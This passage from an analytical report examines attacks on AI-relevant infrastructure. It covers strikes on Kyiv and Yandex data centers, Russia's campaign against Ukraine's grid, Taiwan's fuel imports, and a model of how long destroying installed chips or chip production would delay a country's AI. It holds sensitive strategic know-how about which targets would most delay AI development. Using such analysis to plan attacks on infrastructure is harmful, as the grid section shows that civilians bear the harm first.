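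Repeated attacks did more lasting harm. An attack on September 25 damaged Cosmonova's data center, and a second put it out of operation. Two television channels, Novyny.Live and Armiia TV, suspended broadcasting after the strikes on Kyiv, and the public broadcaster Suspilne lost the video players on its website, which Cosmonova ran. These details come from The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026), a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup data center on October 19, and the telecommunications company said it could not restore operations there. The missile was a much heavier weapon than the drones Russia used on September 23.

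Russia's defense ministry said Ukrainian military intelligence and security agencies used several of the sites. Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian infrastructure. No independent source has confirmed Russia's claims.

Anatolii Frolenkov of 1-IX, an exchange where internet providers connect their networks, thought it would be extremely difficult to cut all of Ukraine off from the internet. Providers can keep duplicate equipment in several places, including abroad, but this is expensive and many had not done it. In Kyiv, having somewhere else to run a service seems to have mattered at least as much as how badly a strike damaged the building.

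### Yandex

Yandex, often called Russia's Google, runs maps, email, taxis, payments and food delivery, and many other Russian companies keep their websites and databases in its cloud. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of its five or six large data centers within four days. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) dates the strikes to October 8 at Sasovo, October 9 at Kaluga and October 11 at Vladimir.

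Yandex confirmed damage at all three sites. A fire forced it to shut down Sasovo, which held tens of thousands of servers. It said that "several data center modules are completely disabled" at Kaluga, its largest computing site, The Free Press Journal reported. It also halted all work at Vladimir.

Two more hits on Yandex sites in the three days after the Sasovo strike make it much less likely that Ukraine hit the data center there by accident. On the day of that strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky also said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on its own data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* treated the intended target as unknown, which was reasonable after one strike. Yandex's building stands on former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool maker whose customers include defense companies, and the regional authorities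 reported a fire at an industrial facility.

A monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in the 24 hours after the first strike. Yandex said its main consumer services were still working, but users had trouble with its email, file storage and payments. Russian Railways' website failed, a bus company near Moscow stopped selling tickets online, and several news outlets went down. After the third strike there were outages in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia too. The pizza chain Dodo could not take orders even in its restaurants, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

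A source familiar with Yandex's systems told The Bell, a Russian business publication, that the company could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. Yandex and Amazon had both planned for the loss of one site, but had serious problems when they lost several at about the same time.

Yandex first restored access to money, transfers and payments, then worked on credit products and transaction histories. Taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message. The company opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which it said normally takes months. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* notes that the zone offered a limited range of services at first. On October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex announced that the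 key functions of all its services were working again, Vedomosti reported. Some features were still missing.

The buildings and machines will take much longer to restore. Experts consulted by the newspaper Kommersant estimated that Yandex would need about six months to replace the damaged equipment, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

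On November 10 Yandex said it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the rest. Meduza calculates that the loss could be roughly 100,000 terabytes. That figure is uncertain, partly because Meduza assumes the percentage refers to all customer data in the cloud. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) applies it only to the data that the strikes affected. Yandex did not disclose how many customers lost data.

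Customers who had used Yandex's own backup tools lost nothing. Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service for the public, did almost as well. It had kept copies of each file at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Engineers spent several weeks rebuilding storage racks and piecing together damaged files. By the end of November they had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. The same drone attack affected both services, so the difference in losses came largely from where the copies were stored. All these figures come from Yandex, which has a commercial reason to understate its losses, but a company trying to hide them would be unlikely to have disclosed the missing 2.84 percent.

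Drones hit data centers belonging to two other Russian companies that month. On October 14, one struck a site in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so it had no customers to cut off. A strike on an unfinished site can still delay the computing power it was meant to provide. On October 18, another drone hit a data center of the internet company VK in the Leningrad region, and VK said its services continued as normal.

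### Yandex's supercomputers

The most important possible loss for AI is Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train its language models. Two, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, reported in October that the strikes might have disabled all three. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the two machines there had probably not survived.

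The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that Yandex said on October 26 that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. Yandex said they would resume training models once they were running again. It did not give a restart date, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

Yandex knows its machines best, but it had good reason to reassure investors and avoid encouraging further attacks. No outsider is known to have inspected the machines. Yandex's statement is plausible, since a fire can close a large site without reaching every hall. Even if it is completely true, the strikes put all three machines out of use for at least two weeks, and longer if the new sites took time to prepare.

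Damage to the machines would be hard to repair because they use Nvidia A100 chips, which American sanctions prevent Russia from buying openly. A supercomputer specialist interviewed by T-invariant also pointed to a worldwide shortage of chips and other components.

The machines are tiny by current standards. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives peak speeds that add up to about 70 petaflops, or 70 quadrillion calculations a second. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, that is equivalent to fewer than 4,000 A100 chips, and an A100 does about a third as much AI work as an H100. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times the machines' combined computing power.

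### How the cases compare

| | Services lost | Time to restore | Data lost | AI capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Two of three zones; banking, payments and delivery apps failed | Unfinished after more than six months (Help Net Security) | Anything held only in one of the three zones | Unknown |
| Amazon, Bahrain | One zone in March, the whole region from April | No date; next update due in early 2027 (The Times of Israel) | Anything held only in Bahrain | Unknown |
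| Kyiv | Internet for about 100,000 households; web hosting; some broadcasting | About two hours for most Utels customers (Antoniuk); Datagroup's data center is beyond repair | No total known | None known |
| Yandex | Payments, taxis, email, file storage and the cloud, in varying degrees | Three weeks for key functions; about six months to replace equipment, by experts' estimate (Meduza) | 2.84% of cloud customers' data; none for users of its backup tools | Three supercomputers offline, undamaged according to Yandex |

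Services recover much faster than the buildings they ran in. Yandex restored the main functions of its services in three weeks because it still had other data centers and could open another. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain moved to other regions, while Amazon's own facilities there stayed out of action for months. An attack therefore disrupts daily life for days or weeks but can keep the owner from using the site for much longer, especially if the attacker strikes again.

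Small numbers of drones were enough to do this. Amazon reported two direct hits and one near miss in March, and one day's attack closed the Yandex site at Sasovo. It is mostly unknown how many drones the attackers launched and how many the defenders shot down, so these cases show what happens when a drone gets through but provide little evidence of how often one would.

Attacks that cause long outages are also more likely to become known, because companies have to explain an outage to their customers but can keep quiet about a hit that does no visible harm. VK's data center kept working, and there may be similar cases that nobody reported, so the average strike could be less damaging than the ones at Sasovo and in the UAE.

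### From cloud sites to AI campuses

Backups made the biggest difference for Yandex's customers, but they would be much less help to an AI developer that lost its largest campus. A cloud customer mostly needs its data and an ordinary amount of computing power, which it can rent elsewhere. The AI developer could restore a saved copy of its model, but it would struggle to find enough chips to continue training.

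For an AI campus, the time to repair the site therefore matters more than the time to restore a service. The six-month estimate for Yandex is the closest thing to a measurement of repair time, but it covers mostly ordinary servers bought by a company under sanctions. An American company could buy freely, but it would need far more equipment and would compete for chips that are already scarce.

It is also unclear how damage grows with the size of a site. A campus with several large buildings might lose one and keep the rest running, much as the strike at Kaluga disabled only some of the modules. But the buildings may share power and cooling, and when some of the chips working on a training run fail, the rest can halt too. Nobody has attacked such a campus, and estimates based on smaller sites could be too high or too low.

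The strikes also do not show whether an attack could change who leads in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks on Yandex to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia is already so far behind, by as much as three to five years according to an estimate it cites from a Kremlin-aligned university. Sberbank, Yandex's main competitor in AI, says Russian developers trail by six to nine months. Russia is behind by either estimate, so slowing it would not give anyone else the lead, and Ukraine was not trying to win an AI race.

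Yandex was able to move its supercomputers within 18 days of the first strike because they were small enough to fit into other buildings. The chips in a gigawatt campus could also survive a strike, but they would be useless until their owner repaired the site or found somewhere else with enough electricity to run them.

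## What the war on Ukraine's grid shows about power supply

A country might be able to stop a rival's AI project without damaging any data centers, by cutting off their electricity. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power supply since October 2022, and no other case offers better evidence of how much a modern grid can lose and still work.

### Four years of strikes

Ukraine lost about half of its generating capacity in the first year of the war, according to *Ukraine's energy security* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Most of the loss came from Russian troops capturing territory with large power stations, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which had met about a fifth of the country's demand. Missiles caused little of it. *Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* (2024), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes a loss of about 18 gigawatts (GW)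 to the occupation.

The first missile campaign, from October 2022 to February 2023, included at least 13 waves of attacks, aimed mainly at transmission, the network that moves electricity from power stations to cities. By April 2023, 45 percent of the network's large transformers had suffered damage. Between October 10 and the end of December 2022, the average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks out of twelve.

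In March 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power stations. By June, 73 percent of the generating units at Ukraine's thermal plants, which burn fuels such as coal and gas, were out of action. The IEA estimates that the country had only 12 GW of generating capacity left that spring. Some places, including Kyiv, had blackouts of 12 hours a day or more. This damage is harder to work around than damage to substations, because grid operators can sometimes route electricity past a broken substation, but rerouting can't replace lost generation.

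The following winter went better than forecasters had feared. In December 2024 the IEA warned that Ukraine might fall as much as 6 GW short. Repairs restored 3 GW before the cold weather, and mild temperatures held down demand. Many areas still lost power for four hours or more after the year's 13th large attack, on Christmas Day, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group counted 1,951 hours in 2024 when operators limited household electricity across most or all of the country, over 22 percent of the year. Operators cut off groups of customers in turn, so a typical household lost power for only part of that time.

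Ukraine repaired so much in 2025 that it exported more electricity than it imported from June to September. Russia then attacked gas production, and from late October it concentrated on power stations, substations and the plants that heat cities. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia massively shells energy sector over 60 times in 4 years* (2026) reports that Russia used about 12,800 missiles and drones in mass attacks on energy in 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 2,800 from 2022 to 2024.

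This was the hardest winter so far. Strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of capacity, more than half of what had been available in the autumn, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute that studies Eastern Europe. Some outages lasted over 24 hours. In Kyiv, several attacks left about 2 million people without heating for days at a time. DiXi Group (2026) found that planned outages were in force around the clock throughout February and for 284 hours in March.

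The table compares capacity with peak demand. The figures for early 2026 come from the Kyiv School of Economics' *Energy reforms will shape Ukraine's ability to withstand the next winter* (2026).

| Winter | Generating capacity | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 GW, excluding wind and solar (IEA) | About 26 GW (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine) |
| 2023–24 | 17.8 GW (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine) | 18.5 GW (same source) |
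| 2024–25 | About 15 GW (calculated from IEA) | 16.5 GW (IEA) |
| 2025–26, at its worst | Under 10 GW (Kyiv School of Economics) | Over 18 GW (same source) |

In August 2026 Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity since 2022 (bne IntelliNews, *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). That figure includes plants that have since been repaired, so more than a fifth of the capacity may have been working.

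The attacks continued into the next winter. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, called the November 3 attack one of the war's largest on the energy sector, according to UNN's *Russia is carrying out one of the largest attacks* (2026). UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026) reports that the power company DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million households that month, more than in any previous month. Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which has far fewer homes, so many must have lost power several times.

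DiXi Group expects a maximum power shortfall of 2.57 GW in the winter of 2026–27 if the weather is moderate and Russia does little new damage to power stations. If the attacks intensify, the shortfall could reach 5.67 GW, and demand would exceed supply for 68 percent of the winter. These forecasts, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, leave out damage to the substations that supply large cities, so shortages could be worse in some places.

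### Why the grid kept working

Russia has never shut down Ukraine's whole grid for long, partly because Ukraine needs less electricity than it used to. DiXi Group found that consumption in 2025 was 64 percent of the 2021 level, and that businesses and other non-household users had cut theirs by 41.5 percent. Millions of people had left the country, and the war had closed or destroyed many factories, so the grid's apparent resilience partly reflects economic loss.

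Russia has also not directly struck the three nuclear plants that Ukraine still controls, which made up half of the country's generating capacity in October 2025. Attacks on substations have sometimes forced reactors to disconnect from the grid, but a disconnected reactor could return to service much sooner than a bombed one. The result could be very different in a country without nuclear power, or if the attacker were willing to strike nuclear plants.

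Repair times depend heavily on the weapon and the target. Most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and OSW says that crews can usually repair the damage in anywhere from several hours to a dozen. Missiles do more damage. The UN mission describes a thermal power station that took a year to partly restore after the first winter. Missiles hit it again in 2024, workers got some of it running, and a third attack a few weeks later stopped it completely. Replacement equipment often has to be made to order, and some of it takes 12 months or more to manufacture and install.

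Ukraine shortens the wait by keeping spare parts in stock. Foreign partners sent 114 shipments of equipment to its storage hubs over the winter of 2025–26, and the hubs sent 405 shipments on to energy companies, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). By early March crews had partly restored 3.5 GW of the 9 GW damaged since October. In June the government planned to have 6.2 GW back by the next winter (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine needs 6.2 GW of power restored before winter*). Russia could attack the repaired plants again in the autumn, leaving no time to fix them before winter.

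Ukraine can also buy electricity from its neighbors because it joined the European grid in March 2022. In February 2026 it could import about 2.1 GW, and DiXi Group calculates that it used 89.5 percent of this capacity on average. Imports covered about a fifth of consumption that winter. Russia tried to stop the imported electricity from reaching the rest of the country by attacking the network in western Ukraine. Relying on imports also made Ukraine dependent on governments that wanted something from it. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to halt their exports unless Ukraine resumed deliveries of Russian oil, though neither carried out the threat.

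Small generators spread around the country are harder to destroy than one large plant. Shmyhal told parliament that Ukraine added 225 MW of them in 2024 and 762 MW in 2025, according to the Ukrainian news outlet Fakty. He said Kyiv was among the places that had done worst at adding them, and that this directly affected the situation there. The 762 MW added in 2025 was less than a tenth of the capacity that strikes damaged the following winter. Small generators can keep a hospital or a waterworks running, but Ukraine had far too few to replace its power stations.

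The IEA considers air defense the best protection. Ukraine has several ways to stop drones and cruise missiles, but only Patriot interceptors can stop Russian ballistic missiles. By spring 2026, Ukraine had received only about 650 of the type it needs. OSW reports that the first two weeks of the Iran war used up more of these interceptors than manufacturers make in a year. A country defending data centers in the Gulf or power stations in Taiwan would draw on the same small supply.

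Ukraine's grid survived at great expense. Andrienko, Goriunov and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Damages to Infrastructure*, put physical damage to the energy sector at $18.3 billion by February 2026. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) published an estimate that rebuilding and modernizing the sector over ten years would cost $90.6 billion. Power shortages cost the state about 12 billion hryvnias ($280 million) in taxes and customs duties in January 2026 alone, according to The Financial Express. One business owner told Fortune (2026) that running on generators cost 15 to 20 percent more than using the grid. Companies will often pay that to stay open, which helps explain why a power shortage is more likely to slow an economy than to stop it.

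### Cyberattacks and sabotage

Russia first attacked Ukraine's grid years before the full-scale invasion. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. In 2015 technicians restored power by operating the equipment by hand. When malicious software opens a switch, workers can close it again unless the software has also ruined the equipment.

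Access to a grid can be useful to an attacker long before they cause an outage. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese hackers had been inside US energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. It concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these networks during a conflict over Taiwan. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations. The hackers went unnoticed for ten months in one of them, the electricity and water department of a small Massachusetts town.

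Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much damage this access would allow. Using it would alert defenders, who could then look for the same intruders elsewhere. The access is probably better suited to causing confusion in the first days of a war than to keeping a data center without power for months.

Physical sabotage in Europe has also done limited damage so far. On December 25, 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish investigators suspected that an oil tanker had dragged its anchor across it. The cable was out for about half a year, but no one lost power because the two countries had other supplies. A Finnish court later ruled that it lacked jurisdiction and dismissed the case against the ship's officers. In January 2026, arsonists burned cables in Berlin and left around 45,000 households without electricity, some for more than four days. A left-wing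 extremist group claimed responsibility.

Outages of this length would hardly affect a training run that takes months. To stop one for good, a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly or destroy equipment that is slow to replace, and repeated attacks are harder to deny. Covert attacks on the grid mostly cause delays, like the covert sabotage of AI projects that Abecassis criticized.

### An AI campus in a blackout

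When the grid fails, data centers normally switch at once to batteries, which last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Operators of ordinary cloud sites typically keep enough diesel for one to three days and arrange deliveries in case an outage lasts longer. This works well when a storm affects one region, but in a war, hospitals, armies and water companies would want the same diesel.

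The largest AI campuses would use up their fuel very quickly if they ran on diesel generators. A campus that draws 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day. A large generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, so the campus would need 6 million liters a day, or 200 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each. That is about 5,000 metric tons, more than a fifth of the gasoline and diesel that Ukraine, a country of tens of millions of people, imported per day in 2025 while at war (about 22,500 tons, according to OSW).

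| Length of outage | Diesel for the whole campus | Diesel at 5% of normal power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 million liters | 0.3 million liters |
| 1 week | 42 million liters | 2.1 million liters |
| 30 days | 180 million liters | 9 million liters |

Batteries don't solve the problem either. The battery system that DTEK opened in September 2025, at six sites around Ukraine, stores 400 megawatt-hours. It can supply 600,000 homes for two hours, but it would run a 1 GW data center campus for only 24 minutes.

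An operator facing a long outage would probably save the model, switch off most of the chips and use its fuel to protect the equipment and keep essential services running. At 5 percent of normal power, a two-day supply of diesel would last 40 days, but any training run at the site would have to stop.

Some companies accept this risk. Microsoft said in 2025 that the local grid at its Fairwater site in Atlanta was reliable enough to run the AI chips there without on-site generators or backup batteries. Going without them saves money and makes sense if outages are rare and short, but it makes less sense if someone is trying to cause outages.

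A campus with its own power plant can keep running when the grid fails. Most such plants burn natural gas, and a 1 GW campus would need about 5 million cubic meters of it a day. Few sites could store much of that, so the campus would depend on a pipeline. The IEA reported that Russian strikes in early October 2025 took almost 60 percent of Ukraine's gas production offline, but OSW found that output for the whole year fell by only about 7 percent. Ukraine could draw on underground storage and imports while it repaired the wells and processing plants. Gas networks with large stores can recover well, but a campus at the end of a single pipeline could still lose its supply.

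Companies that build their own power plants for AI campuses may be making the campuses safer from attacks on the grid but more attractive as targets. An attacker could disable an on-site plant without blacking out a city, which a government worried about civilian deaths or retaliation might prefer. The turbines also stand next to the data center, so a strike on one could easily damage the other.

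The effect of an attack also depends on the size of the country. Demand in the contiguous United States peaked at about 759 GW in July 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The 9 GW that Ukraine lost in the winter of 2025–26 was half of its peak demand but would be little more than 1 percent of America's. A concentrated attack could still cause severe local shortages, because the American grid is split into separate regions. A nationwide shortage on Ukraine's scale would take far more missiles and drones than Russia has used, and they would have to cross an ocean.

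Cutting off one campus would require much less damage, and its transformers could be hard to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that China makes over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, so the United States might struggle to get replacements in a conflict with China. It recommends a national reserve of key grid equipment, similar to the stocks that helped Ukraine. The reserve would have to include transformers large enough for an AI campus.

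Power is already the main limit on new American data centers. The American Security Project estimated in 2026 that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled. Damage to the grid could slow AI development even if every existing data center kept its power, because repairs would compete with new connections for the same transformers and crews.

### Taiwan's imported gas

Taiwan could lose much of its electricity without any strikes on its power stations, because it imports nearly all of its fuel by sea. It shut down its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and gas supplies almost half of its electricity. Taiwan requires companies to hold at least 11 days' worth of gas and plans to raise this to 14 days in 2027. Qatar had been one of its main suppliers, so the 2026 war with Iran threatened Taiwan's imports even though China was not involved.

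Rationing would make Taiwan's gas stocks last longer. Suppose gas provides half of Taiwan's electricity and the government cuts total electricity use by a quarter, by reducing output only at gas plants. Those plants would burn half as much gas, and an 11-day supply would last 22 days. After that, Taiwan would have to rely on coal, oil and renewable energy.

Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan for *Lights Out?* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Without new deliveries, gas would run out in about 10 days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about 20 weeks. They also found that a blockade would be risky for China, because attempts to break it could lead to a much larger war.

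Taiwan lacks most of Ukraine's main advantages. Ukraine had almost 16 billion cubic meters of gas in storage when the heating season began in 2026, still gets much of its power from nuclear plants, and can import electricity and fuel across its land borders. No power cable connects Taiwan to another country, and repair crews and spare transformers would be of little use if its power stations had no fuel.

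TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, according to S&P Global. During a siege, the government could in principle keep the chip plants powered for several weeks by cutting off other users, though the plants would still need imported materials. Almost everyone else would face longer blackouts.

### Who would lose power first

The strongest reason to doubt that a state could stop AI by attacking the power grid is that most of the harm would fall on other people first. *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine's civilians* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, describes January 2026, when millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day. Hospitals postponed procedures and many schools closed. When elevators stopped, people who couldn't use the stairs were trapped in high-rise apartments. The cold forced some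 residents to leave their homes.

Governments decide who gets the electricity that remains after an attack. Ukraine exempted critical infrastructure from the household rationing schedule, along with companies that imported their own power. The American Security Project wants the United States to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure. The designation would not in itself guarantee them electricity, but a government would probably give them high priority if it thought its AI program might decide the outcome of a war.

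A government could keep an AI campus running through a severe power shortage. A country might have 18 GW of demand, including 1 GW from the campus, and only 10 GW of supply. If everyone took an equal cut, they would each get about 56 percent of the power they needed. If the government kept the campus fully supplied, everyone else would get about 53 percent. Most people would hardly notice the difference, so the shortage would have to become far worse before the extra cuts to everyone else were too large to justify keeping the campus running.

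A government might instead switch the campus off first. Pausing a training run would not kill anyone, and voters without heat might be furious to see a data center using as much electricity as a city. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the grid operator require new large users such as data centers to cut their consumption in an emergency before it turns off homes. Ukraine has also limited industrial power use, according to UNN's *Russia attacked energy infrastructure in six regions* (November 30, 2026). Leaders who saw AI mainly as a business would have little reason to treat it differently from other industries.

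An attack on the general grid is therefore least likely to stop an AI project that the government considers vital, which is the kind a frightened rival would most want to stop. The government could keep the AI campus running for as long as it was willing to leave other people without power. The attack would also impose on millions of civilians the kind of hardship for which the International Criminal Court has sought the arrest of senior Russian officials.

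## How long destroying compute would delay AI

A government can keep a vital AI campus running through a power shortage, so a rival determined to halt its AI work might try to destroy its chips or the plants that make new ones. All three views of how states would behave depend on how much time this would gain the rival, because a government that could recover within months would have little to fear from MAIM, a preventive strike or a threat to a hostage.

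*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* (2026) is a rare attempt to estimate the delay. In its model, attacks on compute set a country back by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they come in the last year before superintelligence. Delaney mentored the author, and Abecassis and Khoja gave feedback, so the paper is not independent of the debate over MAIM, though those three disagree with one another. Little evidence was available before this paper. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the effectiveness of sabotage among its open questions and adds that much of the relevant information is probably classified.

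### How the model works

The model starts from the *effective compute* that a future AI system would need, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers learn to train an equally good AI with half as many calculations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The model uses two targets from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario: an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

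The model's forecast of how much compute each country will have comes mainly from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, in which the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold a year. The author puts China's share of the world total at about 14 percent and assumes it falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. Another AI Futures Project model estimates how fast algorithms improve with a given amount of compute. The author then removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches each target.

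Minimal attacks in this model hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Medium attacks hit both at once. Maximal attacks continue after the first strike and destroy most new compute as it comes into use.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's installed compute, and nothing else, barely changes when it reaches superintelligence. Attacking only the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Attacking both adds little to the peak delay but remains effective until later in the race. Continued attacks cause the longest delays. Even without them, the author expects a serious attempt to involve several dozen targets, rather than the single strike people tend to imagine in public discussion.

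### Why installed chips matter less than new ones

Destroying data centers would delay AI relatively little, even though they hold all the chips in use, mainly because compute grows so quickly. If a country's compute doubles every ten months, it will receive as much computing power in the next ten months as it has accumulated so far.

Let compute double every *T* months, and call the amount at the time of the attack 1. Without an attack, the country would have 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months. Suppose that the attack destroys 90 percent of the installed chips and that new ones keep arriving on schedule. The country then has 2^(*t*/*T*) − 0.9. To see how far behind it is, find the number of months, *d*, by which it would have reached that amount earlier without the attack:

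2^((*t* − *d*)/*T*) = 2^(*t*/*T*) − 0.9

Solving for *d* gives

*d* = −*T* × log2(1 − 0.9 × 2^(−*t*/*T*))

With *T* at 10, the country is 33 months behind immediately after the attack, 8.6 months behind after 10 months, 3.7 after 20 and 1.7 after 30. The country never replaces the missing 0.9, but after 30 months that amount is small compared with a total of 8.

Even the 33-month figure overstates the time lost. A project that needed exactly the compute it had on the day of the attack would recover it in 9.3 months, because chips now arrive much faster than they did when the country first built up its stock. If the project needed the amount due ten months after the attack, it would get there 5.4 months late. A single attack on data centers would cause the six-month delay in Delaney's forecast only if the project was within about eight months of having the compute it needed.

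The result depends heavily on *T*. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it has doubled about every seven months. Using that doubling time would cut the recovery to 6.5 months. A newer Epoch AI analysis, from October 2026, finds that the amount *added* each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is close to the ten months used here. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

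Slower growth would make destroyed compute much harder to replace. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 figures, projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the industry cannot get enough of the machines that print the finest circuits. Compute would then double only every 37 months, and a country that lost 90 percent of its compute would need almost three years to recover, even with every factory working normally. The model's finding that attacks on data centers cause little delay therefore depends on rapid growth, and it could be badly wrong once growth slows.

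### If production stops too

Stopping chip production, by contrast, causes a delay that starts at zero and grows. When the chip plants close, AI developers keep the compute they already have. Ten months later they still have that amount, when they would otherwise have had twice as much, so they are ten months behind. The table shows the delay in months for three cases, again with *T* at 10.

| Months since the attack | 90% of installed compute destroyed | Chip production stopped | Both |
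|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 10 | 43 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 20 | 53 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 30 | 63 |

After about nine months, a country that has lost its supply of new chips is further behind than one that has lost 90% of its existing chips. A country that loses both starts 33 months behind and keeps falling further behind, because it gets no new chips to replace the ones it lost.

Chip production would presumably restart eventually. If it stopped for two years and then resumed at its old pace, a country that had also lost 90 percent of its chips would need about 33 months to regain its former computing power, compared with nine months if production had never stopped. The halt would also delay every later goal by two years, while the delay from the destroyed chips would shrink over time. Chip designs could keep improving during the halt, which would shorten the delay, but rebuilt plants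 might take a long time to reach full output.

How long damaged plants would be out of action therefore matters a great deal. The author assumes that an attack on the most advanced plants would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. This is plausible because these plants are delicate and have few substitutes, but nobody has tested it.

An attacker that left the chip plants alone would have to keep destroying the chips they made. If it destroyed 90 percent of the installed compute and then 90 percent of everything added afterwards, the victim would always have a tenth of the compute it had planned and would stay 33 months behind. This would mean attacking another country's territory month after month, and the delay would start to shrink as soon as the attacks stopped.

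### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A country that had lost most of its compute could reallocate what remained. The author assumes that the government takes 90% of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, and gives it to the leading AI company for research. If the government does this in the same month as a medium attack, it almost eliminates the delay from the attack.

Leading AI projects use a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. The rest ran social media recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other work that a government at war could interrupt.

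Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022. Suppose that it has the same share of the world's total compute and that a leading American project uses 12 percent of the total. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of American compute would leave the country with 7.2 percent of the old world total. If the project were then given nine-tenths of what survived, it would have 6.5 percent, a little over half of what it had before. With a ten-month doubling time, that would put it nine months behind at first, compared with 33 months if it had lost 90 percent of its own compute.

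The project could recover most of those nine months if it stopped serving customers. In the model, the leading company spends 37 percent of its best compute on serving users, so only about 7.6 percent of the world's compute was going into the project's research before the attack. If the project devoted all of its remaining 6.5 percent to research, it would be about two months behind.

If the attack destroyed only 80 percent of American compute, the project would end up with more compute than it had before. The author warns that a limited attack could backfire in this way. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten Washington into giving one company most of the country's chips.

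The transfer would be harder than it looks from the arithmetic. The chips come from several makers, so a project might have to rewrite its software before it could use them all. They would also be spread over many sites, and training across such distances is possible but takes preparation. However, the government would have to deal with few owners, since Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A country that had planned the transfer might manage it in weeks, but without a plan the legal and technical work might take many months and lengthen the delay accordingly.

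There may also be less compute to transfer in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's compute and both kept growing at that pace, they would use about 80 percent within five years. A government would then find few chips outside the leading projects to replace those lost in an attack.

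### Better algorithms

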